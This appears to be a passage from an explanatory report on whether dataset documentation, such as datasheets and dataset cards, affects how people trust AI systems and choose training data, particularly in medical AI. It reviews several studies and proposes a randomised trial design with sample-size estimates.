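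Correct labels made the training data seem more credible, by about three points on a seven-point scale. This credibility also made the system seem more competent to people who saw unbiased results or no results, but not to those who saw biased results. People who considered the data credible were still more willing to rely on the system's advice, even after seeing it fail on every Black face. Chen and Sundar point out that participants saw only four results and may have dismissed the errors as a one-off. Participants also only reported what they would do and didn't have to act on the advice.

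That experiment varied the quality of the labels. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), a study of 597 participants by the same two researchers, varied the racial diversity of the training data and of the people who labelled it. Signs of diversity in either led participants to expect fairer results and to trust the system more. Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust* also reports that participants associated diversity with fairer outcomes.

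One question behind the 2024 study was whether such signs make people overlook biased performance. The answer is less certain than the effect on trust. In their 2023 paper, Chen and Sundar cite earlier work by Chen in which people who expected the system to be fair trusted it more even after encountering biased results, which suggests that the signs can have this effect. But in the experiments with 769 people, biased results dominated participants' opinions once they had seen them. Together, these findings suggest that visible failures lower people's opinion of a system, but a good first impression of its data can still leave them more willing to use it.

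Failures in a hospital are much harder to see than four misread faces. A missed cancer may come to light a year later at another clinic, so an early impression that the data are diverse could last a long time. A vague card that calls the data "diverse", or a badge confirming that a dataset has information on subgroups, could therefore raise trust in a model that nobody has tested on those subgroups. A specific figure, such as "18 patients with the disease", gives much less false reassurance.

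Patients are unlikely to catch the problem, so practitioners still have to read the details. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* tested labels for an AI device in cardiology. Patients' trust depended most on whether a clinician supervised the device, whether a regulator had approved it, how well it performed and what it added to their care. Their trust depended less on whether the developer had tested it at outside hospitals or only on its own data, although that often determines whether a result applies to a particular patient.

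### Choosing differently

Boyd's experiment offers some evidence on whether datasheets affect the choice of dataset. Four of the 11 participants with a datasheet considered replacing the dataset, compared with none of the 12 without one. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

This is less convincing than it sounds. Boyd did not specify in advance that replacing the dataset was the outcome to test, and a researcher who looks through many possible outcomes will find some that reach statistical significance by chance. One participant without a datasheet also considered abandoning the project, which is an even stronger rejection of the data. Counting that person makes the comparison four against one and raises p to about 0.15. The participants were also only talking about what they might do. Nobody had a deadline, a budget or a manager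 who had already paid for the photographs, and no better dataset was available.

Larger studies have measured choice by downloads. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. The 7,433 with non-empty dataset cards accounted for 95% of all downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had all five recommended sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

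These figures don't show that cards attract users. Popularity can also lead to better cards, because users of a popular dataset ask questions, send corrections and volunteer to fill in the blanks. A well-funded laboratory is likely to produce both a useful dataset and a tidy card. Older datasets have had more time to collect both downloads and documentation, and Yang and colleagues suggest that future studies consider creation date and research area. Because 82 datasets received 80% of all downloads, the habits of a few popular projects strongly affect the 95% figure.

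Yang and colleagues also trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card. When they deleted the instructions for using the data, the predicted number fell by 1.85%. The test shows which passages tend to appear in the cards of popular datasets, but not what would happen to real downloads if a curator deleted those instructions.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with model cards that comes closer to measuring cause and effect. The researchers picked 42 fairly popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. One researcher, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a card of about 600 words for each model, which took 40 minutes on average. The team then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card.

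The comparison group removes changes that affected every model. Suppose downloads rose by 12% for models with new cards and by 4% for the others over the same weeks. The estimated effect of the cards would be the difference, 8 percentage points. Liang and colleagues report a moderate increase. This comparison is better evidence than a correlation across existing cards, but three weeks is short, and a newly edited page might attract attention for reasons unrelated to its content.

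Even a large increase in downloads would be weak evidence about how practitioners respond to representation gaps. A good card should attract some users and turn others away, and total downloads combine the two effects. If a children's hospital reads "no patients under 18" and chooses another dataset, the card has worked as intended, but this kind of study counts a lost download. The cards on Hugging Face also contain few warnings: among the 100 most downloaded datasets, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text.

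### Habit, benchmarks and busy hospitals

Researchers often choose a dataset because it is already popular in their field. *DataFinder* (2023), which presents a tool for recommending datasets, found that in every field it covered, more than half of the papers that used any public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the top 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95% combined. A few datasets still dominate research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026).

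*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that research on most tasks was concentrating on fewer datasets over time, and that the field relied heavily on datasets from a small number of elite institutions.

A team that wants to show its method is better has to test it on the data its rivals used, or reviewers can't compare the results. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers use datasets, recounts criticism of the resulting focus on benchmark scores, which can come at the expense of careful testing. A medical imaging researcher may know that CheXpert has no small children and still use it, because leaving it out would make the paper harder to publish, and more information about the gap would not change that incentive.

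Even withdrawing a dataset doesn't reliably stop people from using it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied about 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. The creators of two of them, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, had taken them down in 2019 after criticism, but researchers kept using them through copies and derived versions. Some may not have known about the withdrawal, and a working link to the original documentation would have helped them find out. The same could happen in medicine, where copies of the ISIC skin images circulate without reference to their source.

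Sometimes practitioners have no better dataset to choose. If a developer needs scans from African hospitals and none are available, a card can at most stop the developer from claiming that the model will work there.

Hospitals that buy models can instead test them on their own patients, but many don't. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of these got models from the company that supplied their health-record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to run these checks.

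The 44% covers models built in-house as well as purchased ones, and a hospital could presumably answer yes after testing only some of its models. The share of purchased models tested locally for bias may therefore be considerably lower. The survey also predates the US requirement for model cards, so it can't show whether the cards prompted more testing. But the link between money and testing suggests that many hospitals lack the staff to follow up on a card even if they read it. A small hospital that learns its sepsis model was trained on few older patients still needs an analyst to test the model on that group.

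### Results for patients

No study appears to have measured whether patients fare better when the people who build or buy a model have a dataset card. Studies of noticing and trust can't answer that question, because some of the effect is lost at each later step. Suppose a card leads an extra 30% of teams to notice a gap. If half of those teams act on it, and half of the actions improve the model for the neglected group, the card has helped in 7.5% of projects. These proportions are invented and the true ones are unknown, but a single very low one would remove most of the benefit.

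There also seems to be no randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 that gave clinical developers or hospital buyers different documentation and recorded what they chose. One could exist without being well known, since the relevant work is scattered across medicine, computer science and the study of how people use software. Trials of AI advice are easier to find. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports a trial in which 50 doctors proposed treatment for a patient with chest pain before and after getting help from an AI system. The patient was an actor in a video, either a white man or a Black woman, and the researchers did not reveal that they were also studying the influence of race and sex. The same design would work for a trial of documentation.

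### A trial that would settle the question

The trial could give each participant the realistic task of choosing data for a model that will detect a disease in a population where 12% of patients belong to a particular group. One candidate dataset is large and famous but has only 18 sick patients from that group. The other is smaller and little known but has 210. All participants get the ordinary download pages and articles, and they can open both datasets and count the patients, as a real developer could.

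Boyd found that almost everybody could name a problem when asked, so a trial could compare cards with asking a question, which takes much less work. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would receive completed cards. A second random draw would select half of all participants to answer one question before deciding: "For which patients might these data be inadequate?" The four equal groups would get the cards, the question, both or neither, and researchers could use the whole sample both to test the cards and to test the question.

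The main outcome would be whether participants make a suitable decision, defined before the trial starts. Suitable decisions would include choosing the smaller dataset, combining the two, or refusing to proceed without more patients from the group, but not merely mentioning the gap. The people who score the decisions should not know which documents a participant had. Participants should know only that the study concerns how people select data, since reading "representation gap" in the invitation would prompt them to look for one.

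Each participant should also work on another case in which the famous dataset is adequate, with the cases in random order. Otherwise a card could look successful just by making people suspicious of every dataset. The trial should report needless rejections alongside the main result, because they cost money and delay useful models.

The number of participants a study needs depends on how large an improvement would be worth having. The table gives the sample size for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that 30% of people make a suitable choice without a card. That is roughly the share of Boyd's participants who raised an issue without a datasheet.

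| Suitable decisions without a card | With a card | People with cards | People without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 91 | 91 | 182 |
| 30% | 45% | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| 30% | 40% | 353 | 353 | 706 |

A rise of 15 points seems a fair target, given how much work a card takes. Detecting it would take 80 people in each of the four groups, or about 360 recruits if one in ten drops out. The trial would be 14 times the size of Boyd's study but smaller than Chen and Sundar's. Recruitment would be difficult because participants must be people who select clinical data, and they are busier and scarcer than volunteers in an online survey. The trial would be too small to show reliably whether cards and the question work better together than their separate effects would suggest.

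Researchers could estimate the consequences for patients without treating anyone by training a model on each dataset before the trial and measuring its sensitivity in the group. If sensitivity were 70% with the famous dataset and 85% with the smaller one, and cards moved 15% of participants to the smaller one, average sensitivity would rise by about two percentage points. Researchers could then compare that gain with the cost of writing the cards.

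Buyers need a separate trial because they decide whether to purchase a model and what to check first. Researchers could take hospitals that are about to adopt the same product and randomly assign half to get the company's usual material and half to get a card showing the number of patients and the results for each patient group. The outcome would be whether a hospital tested the model on its own patients by group within six months. Detecting an increase from 44% to 60% in the share of hospitals that did this would take about 150 hospitals in each half. The company would give every hospital the card after six months to avoid withholding safety information for long.

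Measuring missed diagnoses directly in such a trial is unrealistic. Suppose local testing raises sensitivity in the group from 80% to 85%, and an extra 16% of hospitals do the testing because of the card. Average sensitivity across hospitals with cards would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. Detecting that would take nearly 39,000 sick patients from the group in each half of the trial, and more to account for similarities among patients at the same hospital.
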